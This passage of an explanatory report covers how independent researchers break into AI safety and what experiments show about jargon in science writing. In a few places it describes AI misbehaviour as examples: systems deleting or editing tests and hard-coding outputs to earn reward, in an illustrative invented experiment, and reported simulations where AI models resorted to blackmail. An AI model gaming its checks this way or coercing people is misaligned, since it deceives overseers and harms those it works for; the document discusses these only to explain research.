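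The only evidence on this point so far is what fellows think would have happened without the programme. Half of an earlier cohort told MATS that they might otherwise have done independent research over the summer. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but "possibly" is a weak claim. MATS also reports that 30 per cent of respondents to that survey would have come without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field, but they might also have valued the mentoring enough to give up pay for it.

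Even a clean result would measure the fellowship's effect only on applicants near the admission cutoff. The strongest applicants may gain less because they have other options, or more because they get the best mentors. The comparison also can't show whether a fellow who gets a job has merely taken it from an equally good candidate. That should concern funders, but an independent researcher deciding whether to apply mainly needs to know what the fellowship would do for her.

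### Working with people one already knows

Fellowships partly replace the older practice of finding people through friends. Alex Altair, who was wary of strangers when recruiting for his team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to message someone he knew. A formal selection process takes more work. In the summer 2026 round, MATS and its mentors advanced about four applicants to tests, interviews or ranking for every offer they made. A small team without the staff for this can save weeks by hiring an acquaintance.

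When employers overlook a good candidate they don't know, they bear much of the loss but usually never find out. They do find out within months if they hire a bad one, so they learn from experience to be too cautious.

Transformer argues that the habit also narrows the field's ideas. Researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco Bay Area and London often share offices and friends, and sometimes homes, so a view everyone around them holds can come to seem like established fact. One example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Language researchers at universities complained that newcomers to the subject kept rediscovering existing methods.

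These are opinions and examples, and universities have research fashions too. Nobody has measured whether AI safety pursues a narrower range of ideas than other young fields of its size. Still, a few decisions clearly have a lot of influence. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but the programme expected to have only 80 places. Choosing among those mentors also determines which research agendas get new people. MATS says it consults experts with different views for this reason.

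David Krueger described the same closed circle in *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post that condenses several conversations he had with safety researchers outside academia. When he urged them to write up their work for machine learning conferences, they replied that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Pressed further, they said that they didn't know how to write such papers, and then that they were busy and nobody wanted to. Krueger concluded that funders should insist on work that outsiders can read. He also suggested, "cynically", that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled researchers can't easily show that they are wrong.

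Several readers defended the researchers. One, who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" compared with getting comments on a post. Another thought that preparing work for conferences could halve some people's useful research, and that good ideas would reach universities anyway through academics who already follow the field. He had made his own work known to neuroscientists without publishing papers. As for competition, a commenter pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. A simpler explanation is that academic writing is tedious, and people exaggerate its drawbacks to avoid it.

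Krueger's supporters answered that most of the benefit of a clear paper goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will write too few. They also doubted that everyone could do what the neuroscience writer had done, since he was unusually energetic and had a doctorate. Some proposed putting the work on arXiv and skipping the conference as a compromise. That was a good answer in 2023 and still suits experimental work, but arXiv's rule on position papers now excludes many conceptual arguments.

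The case for speed is persuasive for researchers who already have readers. If ten good specialists comment on a post within two days, its author loses little by skipping peer review. An unknown author may get no comments, and so gain neither criticism nor credibility from posting. A conference at least obliges a few people to read her paper. One of the commenters had shown LessWrong posts to people working in machine learning, and summed up their usual reaction as "never heard of the author, I assume there is a reason for that".

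## First-hand accounts by independent researchers

Specialists sometimes adopt work by an author whose background they don't know. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, describing an odd observation about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The post gave no employer, degree or co-author. Many papers have since cited it, and Bau Lab, a university research group, teaches the post's method in a course. The lab credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret the inner workings of a GPT-like model.

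### The logit lens

GPT-2 predicts the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word. The largest version works through 48 layers, and after each layer it has a list of 1,600 numbers for every position in the text. At the end it multiplies the last list by a fixed table of weights. This gives a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Nostalgebraist applied that last step to the earlier lists as well:

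p_ℓ = softmax(W·h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, W is the table of weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result, p_ℓ, is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ.

This could easily have produced gibberish, because a network's intermediate results don't have to be in the same form as its final answer. The earliest layers did sometimes give nonsense, but a decent guess usually appeared somewhere in the middle of GPT-2, and later layers refined it. After the letters "an aut", for example, an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "autoregressive".

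Nostalgebraist published the code in an online notebook so that sceptics could run the test themselves, which makes a stranger's claim easier to accept. Nostalgebraist also warned that the method shows only part of what a model is doing, and researchers who later built on it found that on another model, GPT-Neo, it gave no readable guesses before layer 21.

Readers also improved the work. Nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. Two commenters pointed out that the charts compared each layer only with the final output, and suggested comparing it with the input as well. The jump away from the input then looked much smaller, and the model turned out to preserve some rare words, such as "plasma", for later use. Nostalgebraist added the new charts to the post and thanked both readers.

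This success is of limited use to a newcomer planning a career, because the pseudonym hides the author's starting position and the author doesn't say how long the work took. Regular LessWrong readers may also have already known the name. The case shows that a forum post can enter the research literature without institutional credibility, but not how many equally good posts went unnoticed.

### Grants for forum posts

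John Wentworth describes how he started in more detail. He studies agency, which is roughly what it takes for a system to have goals. He left a data science job in late 2018, tried several things over the next year, and won his first grant in late 2019 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks to humanity's future. He never went to graduate school, though he says his undergraduate courses looked much like a doctoral programme. In about 2021, when he was 29, he expected to make around $90,000 for the year and published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

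One independent researcher wrote a grant application in about a day, but only because he had already done most of the work in public posts. He thinks many applicants fail because they have no idea what the main obstacles in the field are or how their project would help with them. He advises writing down the most important problems and a plan for solving them, and publishing the reasoning behind the plan as well as the results. He also recommends putting examples before abstractions, because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. Experienced researchers ignore most posts, so he suggests messaging them directly to ask for comments.

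Wentworth guessed that a large majority of people who could clearly explain the problem and their plan would get funding. He knew some of the grantmakers, which makes his guess somewhat more credible, but he didn't have the fund's records. He also said in the comments that funders then had enough money to back projects they thought were probably mistaken.

A researcher whom Wentworth calls Steve replied that his own path had taken longer. Steve took up alignment as a hobby in March 2019, while working full-time and raising children. By his own account, his first original ideas were bad. He blogged about different ideas for about a year, then applied to the same fund. It rejected him and gave him advice he had little time to follow. Meanwhile, people passed his application around, and another funder offered him a grant a few months later.

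Steve's work had hardly changed between the rejection and the offer, so his success depended partly on who happened to read his application. He could wait for the right reader because he still had a salary. If he had quit his job first, the same rejection might have ended his attempt.

### Eight months to a workshop paper

In 2026 another independent researcher described on LessWrong how they got their first AI security paper into a workshop at ACNS, an academic conference on applied cryptography and network security. Working with one collaborator, who was also independent, they spent two weeks convincing themselves that the idea could work, four months building and testing it, and four more months writing, including some strategic mistakes. Before submitting, they put the chance of rejection at 70 per cent. They treat the acceptance as proof that this forecast was wrong, but one acceptance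 doesn't prove that, because the forecast gave it a 30 per cent chance.

Unusually, this author also mentions people who didn't succeed. About a dozen of their friends had taken BlueDot courses. Very few of the group, the author included, went on to publish peer-reviewed technical safety research. Many applied to MATS or similar fellowships, and none got in. All of them still wanted to contribute, and they blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance for their giving up. One person's friends are a small and unrepresentative sample, but none of the other accounts comes closer to giving a success rate.

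### Attempts that failed or stalled

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher and then stopped. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he lists what he did month by month. He had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, far from the offices of alignment researchers. He began in April 2016 as a research student, experimenting with ways to interrupt AI systems that learn from rewards. He then took part-time work and wrote code to persuade particular organisations to hire him. One of them, Ought, turned him down, but he improved its software anyway.

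In 2019 Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, gave Möhn nine months of funding. Möhn used it to build software, read the field's main writings, draw up 23 possible projects and start one of them. When the money ran out in January 2020, he applied to two funds, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp then accepted him and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to live on during the camp.

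Möhn blamed himself and revised his explanation several times. In the original post he stressed weak results and weak relationships with people who could have vouched for him. Two weeks later he added that his biggest mistake had been chasing results and jobs before learning the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. In May 2021 he added that doing so would also have helped him build relationships with researchers in that area. These explanations are all plausible and unusually frank, but he had no way to test them. The explanations that successful researchers give call for the same caution.

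*My first year in AI alignment* describes a less definite outcome. Its author, a software engineer who had studied mathematics and physics and dropped out of college twice, spent most of 2022 on the theoretical question of what optimisation is, which began as a four-week course project. The author had no mentor or regular collaborator, and partly blamed their own reluctance to seek people out. They managed a lifelong attention problem well enough to work by paying someone to sit beside them.

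At the end of the year, the author felt much less confused about optimisation but couldn't tell whether anyone else would benefit from the work. People who heard the ideas found no serious fault in them, but nobody said they could use them. The commenters on the post were warmer. One had wanted work like this while the author was still looking for signs that it was useful, and had started a similar project after finding the existing material unsatisfactory. This commenter pointed out that sharing unfinished work could save other newcomers time.

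In 2023 a programmer with a full-time remote job explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do good with evidence and reasoning, why they had not yet become a full-time alignment researcher. They needed money to do research, but to get it they first had to show evidence of research ability. Producing that evidence in the evenings was hard because they slept badly and were tired after work. They also worried that publishing their best ideas might do harm by helping companies build more powerful AI. Someone with this worry may have to hold back the work that would impress a funder. The programmer was about to start the online part of Wentworth's MATS stream and hoped to go full-time within a year or two.

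Another newcomer, aged 38, had worked on products at large technology companies and coached couples before becoming interested in how people come to trust AI systems. She applied for jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and FAR.AI and for two fellowships, and got none of them. Each application led her to write an essay, which she posted on her Substack newsletter. Her readers were kind but never challenged her. When she posted in AI communities, strangers criticised her ideas in detail, which she found far more useful. By the end of the account she had no position, but her ideas were clearer and she was still looking for someone to help her build and test them.

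A researcher with a background in policy and international relations followed the common advice to stop applying for jobs and just do useful work. They read fellowship project lists, talked to several experts, and chose a question about AI and the regulation of biological risks. After mapping the relevant rules and planning the study, they discovered that someone at an organisation in the field was already working on almost the same topic. That work wasn't public, and none of the experts had known about it.

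A commenter encouraged the researcher to publish what they had. The researcher replied that the work was only preparatory, and that a paper on the same question would have added little. They proposed that newcomers who take a project from a public list write a dated comment under it, so that the next person can ask whether it is still going. This takes little effort, but it wouldn't have revealed a project that an organisation had never announced. Employees hear about such projects from colleagues, but an outsider may not learn of them even after asking ten helpful people.

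Finished work can also be hard to find. Another AI governance researcher completed two training programmes, wrote a 24-page paper for one and won an award for a piece in the other, but neither programme had put the work on its website. The researcher asked three arXiv authors for an endorsement and heard nothing back. They then wrote a shorter, funnier version for Substack and the Effective Altruism Forum, cutting a historical section they were proud of to one paragraph.

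### Short sprints or one problem

The researcher who wrote the workshop paper disagrees with what may be the best-known advice for newcomers, that of Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind. A friend of the researcher had summed up Nanda's approach as "do short sprint projects alone". The researcher instead recommends finding a collaborator, choosing one problem and keeping at it when it gets difficult.

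*How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) suggests spending at most a month on basics, then two to four weeks on practice projects lasting one to five days each. After that, Nanda recommends sprints of one or two weeks, with moving on as the default after each unless the project looks truly promising. He expects the sprints to lead eventually to a longer project.

He doesn't recommend working alone, though. He calls finding a mentor a major priority and says collaborators are much easier to find. The misunderstanding probably arises because he wrote most of the guide for readers who don't have a mentor yet. The workshop author noticed his remark about collaborators but reasonably thought he should have emphasized it more.

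They do disagree about when to give up. Nanda fears that beginners will cling to a bad idea, whereas the workshop author found that switching projects whenever they became hard had prevented any substantial contribution. Which of them is right depends largely on how well a beginner can judge a project after two weeks. Suppose that half of her ideas would lead to a paper in four months and the other half never would. If she gives each idea the full four months, she will need eight months on average to get a paper. If she works in two-week sprints and recognises a good idea with probability q, the average time in months is

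1/q + 3.5.

The first term is the time she spends finding a project she recognises as good, and the second is the time she needs to finish it. She needs a little under five months if q is 0.8, but eight and a half if q is 0.2, because she keeps dropping good projects. The formula leaves out the chance that she mistakes a bad idea for a good one, so the real advantage of sprints is smaller.

A mentor or collaborator can raise q by telling her whether she has met an ordinary difficulty or a dead end, so the two pieces of advice are more compatible than they seem. Sprints make more sense for someone with a person to consult. Nanda has seen many such people because he supervises MATS fellows, and he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made to them. The workshop author also began with what was effectively a sprint, spending two weeks checking whether the idea could work at all.

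How quickly a researcher learns something also depends on the field. Nanda recommends mechanistic interpretability to people learning on their own partly because experiments need few resources and give quick answers. Two weeks is often enough to learn something in that field. The theorist working on optimisation would have learned very little in that time, since a whole year hadn't settled whether that project was worthwhile.

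Neither adviser's own career is a good test of the advice. When AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, interviewed Nanda, he was working independently, but he had already co-written some of the field's best-known papers and was about to join DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, that his rapid progress was "mostly luck", partly because he had entered the field while it was tiny. The workshop author estimates that a collaborator provides about 80 per cent of the reality check a mentor would, but this is one person's impression. The same author recommends emailing researchers who have written related papers, but admits to never having done so.

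### Forum posts or workshop papers

Wentworth built his career on forum posts, while the workshop author thinks newcomers should submit to peer review even if they expect rejection. Reviewers have to write comments, which the author calls "basically free mentorship". Acceptance also gives an unknown researcher a credential and an invitation to meet others in the field.

The workshop author sees almost no downside, but they spent four months writing the paper. Attending a workshop can also mean paying for travel and registration, which is harder without an employer. Reviewers vary widely in how much they help. Forum readers gave Nostalgebraist a specific, correct objection for free.

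But forum posts can go unanswered. A 50-year-old independent researcher warned in a comment on Wentworth's post that good new ideas might get little interest on LessWrong, because many regulars prefer particular problems and styles of work. An author who gets no replies can't tell whether specialists read the post and found it weak or never opened it, whereas a workshop rejection usually comes with reasons.

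The choice also depends on whom the author needs to convince. Wentworth's funder and closest colleagues read LessWrong, so a post reached them directly. Academic security researchers are more likely to notice a workshop paper. Nanda tells beginners that blog posts are a fine start, but that outsiders can assess an arXiv paper more easily, and that writing one takes little extra effort once a good post exists. He adds that people overestimate how good a workshop paper has to be.

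For an experiment, a short public version followed by a workshop submission would get most of both benefits, with a small loss of anonymity. A conceptual argument fits the forum better, since arXiv may decline it as a position paper and many workshop organizers want experiments. Nanda also believes people will care about good enough work even if a "random independent researcher" wrote it. That is true of the logit lens, but too optimistic as a general rule, because people have to open a work before they can tell it's good.

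### What successes and failures have in common

The successful researchers wrote in public, asked for help and kept going after setbacks. Most of the others did too.

| Researcher | Income at the start | Help from others | Public work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgebraist | Not stated | Corrections from readers | Forum post and code | Widely used method |
| Wentworth | Left job about a year before first grant | Knew some grantmakers | Forum posts | Repeated grants |
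| Steve | Full-time job | People passed on his application | Forum posts | Grant |
| Workshop author | Not stated | One collaborator | Workshop paper | Paper accepted |
| Möhn | Part-time job, then nine months' funding | Money from a leading researcher | Code and forum posts | Left after four years |
| Optimisation theorist | Some support from the community | No regular collaborator | Forum posts | Unclear after a year |
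| Programmer | Full-time job | Mentoring about to begin | Few results | Not yet full-time |
| Career changer | Not stated | Criticism from strangers | Essays and forum posts | No position |
| Policy researcher | Contract job | Talks with several experts | None from this project | Stopped on finding similar work |

Möhn had published code and won the support of a leading researcher, but he still couldn't get another grant. Steve and the programmer both kept full-time jobs. This gave Steve time to wait, but it left the programmer too tired to write. The optimisation theorist stayed with one problem, as the workshop author recommends, and ended the year unsure of its value. None of these approaches is enough on its own, though any of them might improve a person's chances.

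The clearest difference is that other people could use the successful researchers' work. People ran the logit lens on their own models, and funders wanted more of Wentworth's posts. Nobody told the theorist that the optimisation work was useful to them. But being useful to others is close to a definition of success, so this difference explains little. It does suggest a quick precaution, which is to ask two or three likely users what they would do with a result before spending months on it. Even this can fail, as the policy researcher consulted experts and was unlucky.

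### Why the record looks better than the odds

Independent researchers who succeed have more reason to write about how they did it than those who fail, and readers have more reason to share their accounts. This can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose that 1,000 people try independent research and 40 succeed. If half of those who succeed and 5 per cent of those who fail write about it, there will be 20 accounts of success and 48 of failure. If people read each account of success five times as often as each account of failure, about two-thirds of what they read will describe success, although only 4 per cent of the attempts succeeded.

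These numbers are invented, and accounts of failure do sometimes find readers. Möhn says that his account of leaving became his most popular LessWrong post. Still, the programmer's optimism came partly from watching Tamsin Leake, an independent game developer, win a grant and start an alignment non-profit very quickly. The programmer could not as easily see the people who had tried the same thing and gone back to their jobs.

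Advice is hard to check for the same reason. One LessWrong reader who praised Wentworth's guide wanted to see a review by someone who had started a career by following it. Another reader had just given notice at work, had about three years of savings, and asked how soon he could find out whether he was suited to research. He proposed an eight-week trial, and Wentworth suggested 12 to 16 weeks. A report on how it went, even if it went badly, would have been more useful to the next person than another success story.

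Conditions have also changed since the older accounts were written. Wentworth called the Long-Term Future Fund the best source of money for this work, whereas in 2025 Nanda pointed newcomers in his own field to an early-career programme at the funder Open Philanthropy. arXiv and LessWrong have both tightened their rules since Wentworth and Möhn wrote, and MATS now gets far more applicants. Research has also become faster in some ways. In 2025 Nanda noticed that his fellows were much better than those of six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. But everyone else has those models too, so a project that would have impressed a funder in 2019 may not stand out today.

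A better estimate of the odds would start with everyone who tried. LessWrong would be a good place to count them, because its public list of rejected posts shows some of the failures. Researchers could take everyone who submitted a first post about alignment in a given month, including those the moderators rejected, and find out two years later who had published a paper, won a grant, found a job in the field or stopped. If 5 per cent of 300 people succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 3 to 8 per cent. That would be precise enough to be useful to someone with three years of savings, though the count would still miss people like the policy researcher, who stopped before having anything to post.

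## Experiments on technical language and lay readers

Officials and members of the public seldom read LessWrong or arXiv. They come across AI safety research, if at all, in a news story, a social media post or a short briefing, and can follow it only if the author has correctly guessed what they already know. Researchers in psychology and communication have tested how wording affects such readers, mostly with topics like surgical robots and flood risk. They asked readers about AI safety in only one experiment, and designed none to test work by independent researchers.

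### Why specialists misjudge their readers

Specialists often can't tell which of their words are difficult. Rakedzon, Segev and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic jargon identifier for scientists engaging with the public*, put this down partly to the curse of knowledge, which means that people forget they once didn't know what they know now. They built a free online tool to help. It looks up how often each word appeared in about 250,000 BBC articles from 2012 to 2015, and treats a word as jargon if it appeared fewer than 50 times and as common if it appeared more than 1,000 times. A text's score is

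score = 100 − M/2 − J,

where J is the percentage of its words that are jargon and M is the percentage in between. A text with 10 per cent in-between words and 6 per cent jargon scores 89.

Even a little jargon can make a text hard to understand. Rakedzon and colleagues cite one estimate that people need to know 98 per cent of the words in a text to understand it accurately, and another, based on non-native readers, that they need at least 95 per cent. A 200-word summary could therefore contain at most four unknown words by the first estimate, or ten by the second. Rakedzon and colleagues ran 5,000 pairs of abstracts and lay summaries from two biology journals through the tool. The lay summaries had less jargon than the abstracts but still more than these limits allow, even though the journals had told authors to avoid complex terms.

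A word counter also misses much of the difficulty in AI safety, where many technical terms are ordinary words with unusual meanings. Brigitte Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, gives the example of "alignment", which lay people may think means making AI generally good or safe, while researchers often have in mind specific technical problems such as reward hacking. Nerlich studies science communication and was describing her own confusion, partly with help from an AI chatbot, so this is an informed impression and not a survey result.

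Replacing such a term can change the claim. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends saying "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". Most people will understand that phrase, but it describes something slightly different. For example, developers can switch off a system that deletes tests to earn its reward whenever they like, so it is under human control, but it is still misaligned because it isn't doing what they intended.

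A reader can also know every word and still get lost. AI safety writers use the term inferential distance for the number of steps between what a reader knows and the claim an author wants to make. To see why more training can make reward hacking more common, a reader has to accept five things:

1. Developers train a system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line.
2. Training depends on a score.
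3. A computer program usually works out the score.
4. A system can score well without doing the job.
5. Training strengthens whatever scored well.

A machine learning specialist already knows most of this and may start her explanation at the fourth step. If a lay reader has a 90 per cent chance of following each step, the chance of following all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. An official who already knows the first two steps has a 73 per cent chance of following the rest. The 90 per cent is invented, and a reader who misses an early step will probably find the later ones harder, so the real losses could be greater.

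Some authors use words they know are difficult. Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, told the freelance writer Chris Woolston that early-career researchers tend to rely on technical language to show that they belong. Independent researchers may feel this pressure more than most, because they have no employer whose name would suggest that they belong. Borowiec (2023) adds in *Ten simple rules for scientists engaging in science communication* that scientists struggle to be easy to understand while staying as precise and authoritative as they would like.

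### Jargon with and without definitions

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Each person was randomly assigned to a version with ten technical terms per paragraph or one with plain replacements. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example in which the jargon version referred to a surgical robot's "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the plain version described programming that makes the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky". Some readers could hover over an underlined term to see a definition, which used the same words as the plain version.

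Readers used a seven-point scale to rate how easily they took in the text. The average rating was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 0.9 points. Offering definitions made no detectable difference to the ratings.

Shulman, who worked on the experiment, probably went too far in concluding that defining terms doesn't undo the damage. Readers had to stop and look for the definitions, and some may not have bothered. The experiment didn't test explaining a term in the same sentence, which is less work for the reader. Bullock and colleagues also didn't measure comprehension, so the definitions may have helped people understand the text without making it feel easier.

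Jargon also seems to have made people more inclined to argue with the text. Plain wording raised ease by 0.70 points, and each extra point of ease went with 0.29 points less resistance to the message. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that plain wording lowered resistance by about 0.2 points. By the same method, Bullock and colleagues estimate that jargon raised the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and lowered support for them by 0.08.

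They call these large effects because their statistical models explain about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk and support. But the models include differences in ease and resistance that jargon didn't cause, and a change of 0.11 points is small on a seven-point scale. Although the experiment randomized who saw jargon, it didn't randomize who found the text easy, so people who already disliked science might have found it harder and resisted it more, whatever words it used.

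The same 650 people also answered questions about themselves, and Shulman and colleagues reported the results in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). Those who had read jargon were less interested in science and thought they were worse at it. Shulman told Ohio State University that difficult words are "a signal that tells people that they don't belong". For an author who wants people to keep reading about AI safety, this discouragement may matter more than the small change in readers' opinions of robots. People answered right after reading, so the study doesn't show how long the discouragement lasted.

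### An urgent topic

Jargon may do less harm when readers badly want the information. For *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) ran an online experiment with 393 Americans between 24 March and 4 April 2020, when most states were entering lockdown. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, either with or without jargon.

| Topic | Effect of jargon on ease of reading (seven-point scale) | 95% confidence interval |
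|---|---|---|
| Emergency policy | −0.74 | −1.17 to −0.30 |
| Flood risk | −0.47 | −0.90 to −0.04 |
| COVID-19 | +0.11 | −0.31 to +0.54 |

Shulman and Bullock attribute the pattern to motivation. They suggest that frightened people will work through a difficult text about the thing that frightens them, while readers with no such reason give up or find fault with it. This is plausible, but they didn't measure motivation directly. The jargon may also have become familiar, since by late March 2020 people had heard a great deal about the virus on the news. Only about 65 people read each version, so jargon may still have done moderate harm in the COVID-19 group, and the difference between COVID-19 and flood risk could be due to chance.

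Their credibility figures further complicate the usual advice. For emergency policy, they estimate that jargon lowered the message's credibility by 0.22 points because it made the text harder to read. But among people who found the text equally easy, those who saw jargon rated the message 0.35 points more credible. Together these give a net gain of about 0.13 points, which is a rough figure because the 0.35 is an average over all three topics. Still, it suggests that jargon impresses some readers even though it makes the text harder for them to read.

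AI safety writers can't assume that their readers feel the urgency people felt in March 2020. An official dealing with an AI incident might put up with technical terms, but someone scrolling through a feed probably won't.

### Jargon in weak explanations

Jargon can make a bad explanation seem better. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) showed this in nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read a circular explanation of why certain sweets give off sparks when crushed. It said only that crushing them can produce light. Others read the same explanation with "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" added. These terms explain almost nothing, but adding jargon to circular explanations made people 0.68 points more satisfied with them. Replacing plain words with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.40 points, even though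 people found the explanation harder to understand.

When an explanation covered every step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no detectable difference to satisfaction, but replacing plain words with jargon lowered it by 0.39 points. Complete explanations in plain words also scored well above circular ones with jargon.

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that lay readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. Their evidence is that readers saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and that made-up words such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect to real ones.

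People writing about AI safety have many chances to make this mistake. A newcomer might write that a system deleted its tests because of specification gaming. That term, which means much the same as reward hacking, only names the behaviour, so the sentence explains nothing, but both a lay reader and the newcomer may take it for an explanation.

Cruz and Lombrozo found that asking people to explain the phenomenon themselves lowered their satisfaction with the jargon-filled circular explanations by 0.42 points and slightly raised their satisfaction with the plain ones. An author can test a draft the same way by asking a friend outside the field to explain why the system deleted the tests. The answer will show whether the text explained it, whereas a friend who is asked "Does that make sense?" may say yes out of politeness.

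### Simpler summaries written by AI

Authors who can't simplify their own work could ask a language model to do it. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, tested this with papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal. *PNAS* publishes a short "significance statement" by the authors beside each abstract. In 34,584 papers, these statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts. Markowitz then had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write statements for 800 of the abstracts using the journal's instructions for authors. GPT-4 used more common words than the scientists had, and its statements were easier to read.

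In two experiments, American adults read some statements by GPT-4 and some by scientists, and rated each statement's author on a seven-point scale.

| The author seems | GPT-4, 274 readers | Scientists, 274 readers | GPT-4, 250 readers | Scientists, 250 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |
| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |

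Readers in the first experiment found the simpler text's author more credible and trustworthy. The second experiment used 20 pairs of statements instead of five, and these gains were much smaller and could be due to chance. In both experiments, readers thought the simpler text's author was slightly less intelligent. They also thought GPT-4's statements were more likely than the scientists' to have been written by a human.

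The second experiment also tested understanding. When people summarised the research in their own words, those who had read GPT-4's version scored about 28 per cent higher on average. They did only slightly better on a multiple-choice question, and chance could explain that difference. Two OpenAI models marked the summaries and may have given higher marks to wording that resembled GPT-4's. The experiment is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that simpler text improves understanding.

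The gains would probably be smaller for a typical paper. Markowitz chose the pairs in which GPT-4 had simplified the vocabulary most, so the scientists' original statements were unusually difficult. He also notes that simplifying can remove nuance, and recommends that experts check AI-written summaries in future studies. An independent researcher is the expert on her own paper, so she can ask a model for a plain version and check every sentence against her results, which would take perhaps half an hour.

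### Human-like descriptions of AI systems

Plain writing about AI often makes the systems sound like people. "The model thinks" is shorter than a description of what the software computes, but critics say such phrases lead readers to expect too much of AI or to misjudge who is responsible for it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the wording changes people's views. The main comparison involved 718 American adults without a background in computer science.

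Each person read seven or eight pages of news and explanatory articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Hou and colleagues had edited every article into two versions. In one, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, people answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, AI replacing workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

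The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 for "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if there is no effect as under the alternative. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured "no effect" on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

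This is useful evidence against a strong immediate effect, but weaker evidence about the effect of habitual exposure, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Almost nine in ten participants had used a chatbot, and most had presumably heard people describe AI in human terms for years, so a few pages of careful wording could hardly undo that. The articles were also neutral explanations. A claim that a system "wanted" to cheat might influence readers more, because it accuses the system of wrongdoing.

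In what Hou and colleagues call the Doomsday condition, a further 97 people read three unedited texts about severe risks: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news report about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and an account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Afterwards, they saw AI's effect on society less favourably (with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (with a Bayes factor of about 37). Their views hardly changed on whether AI would replace human workers or on how much responsibility users and developers bear.

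The result on society is more reliable than the one on safety testing because people answered the same question before and after. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing each time, and the later ones may have led to less confident answers. They compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, so they can't rule this out.

On the questions about losing control of AI, agreement fell by only 0.14 points among Doomsday readers. It fell by 0.29 to 0.75 points among everyone else, probably because the later statements were more extreme, such as one that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. The Doomsday group therefore ended up more worried than the other readers, although its own drop, taken alone, could suggest that the warnings had no effect or even reassured people. Hou and colleagues class this outcome as inconclusive,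 but a comparison between the groups might well have shown an effect.

The condition combined several risks with a famous scientist's name, so it can't show which part of the texts affected people. Trials that vary the risk itself are better evidence on which risks persuade. The experiment suggests that content matters more than human-like wording, at least at first. Authors still have a good reason to avoid "wanted to cheat", because a count of deleted tests doesn't show what, if anything, a system wanted.

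### One finding written for three readers

The three versions below are illustrations based on an invented experiment with invented numbers, and nobody has tested the wording on readers. Suppose our researcher has finished counting deleted tests and wants to describe her count to a specialist first.

> In 40 of 500 RL episodes on repository-repair tasks (8.0%; 95% CI 5.9–10.7%), the policy obtained full reward by editing or deleting test files. With the test directory read-only, it did so in 0 of 500 episodes, but hard-coding of expected outputs rose from 15 episodes to 41.

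This version keeps the sample size, the uncertainty and the exact loopholes, so a specialist can judge the result and think about a fix. Almost no one else would be able to follow it. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and the "policy" is the rule the system has learned for choosing its next action, but an official would think of a government policy and not understand how it could edit a file. The text also doesn't explain why the result matters outside the laboratory.

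For an official, she might write:

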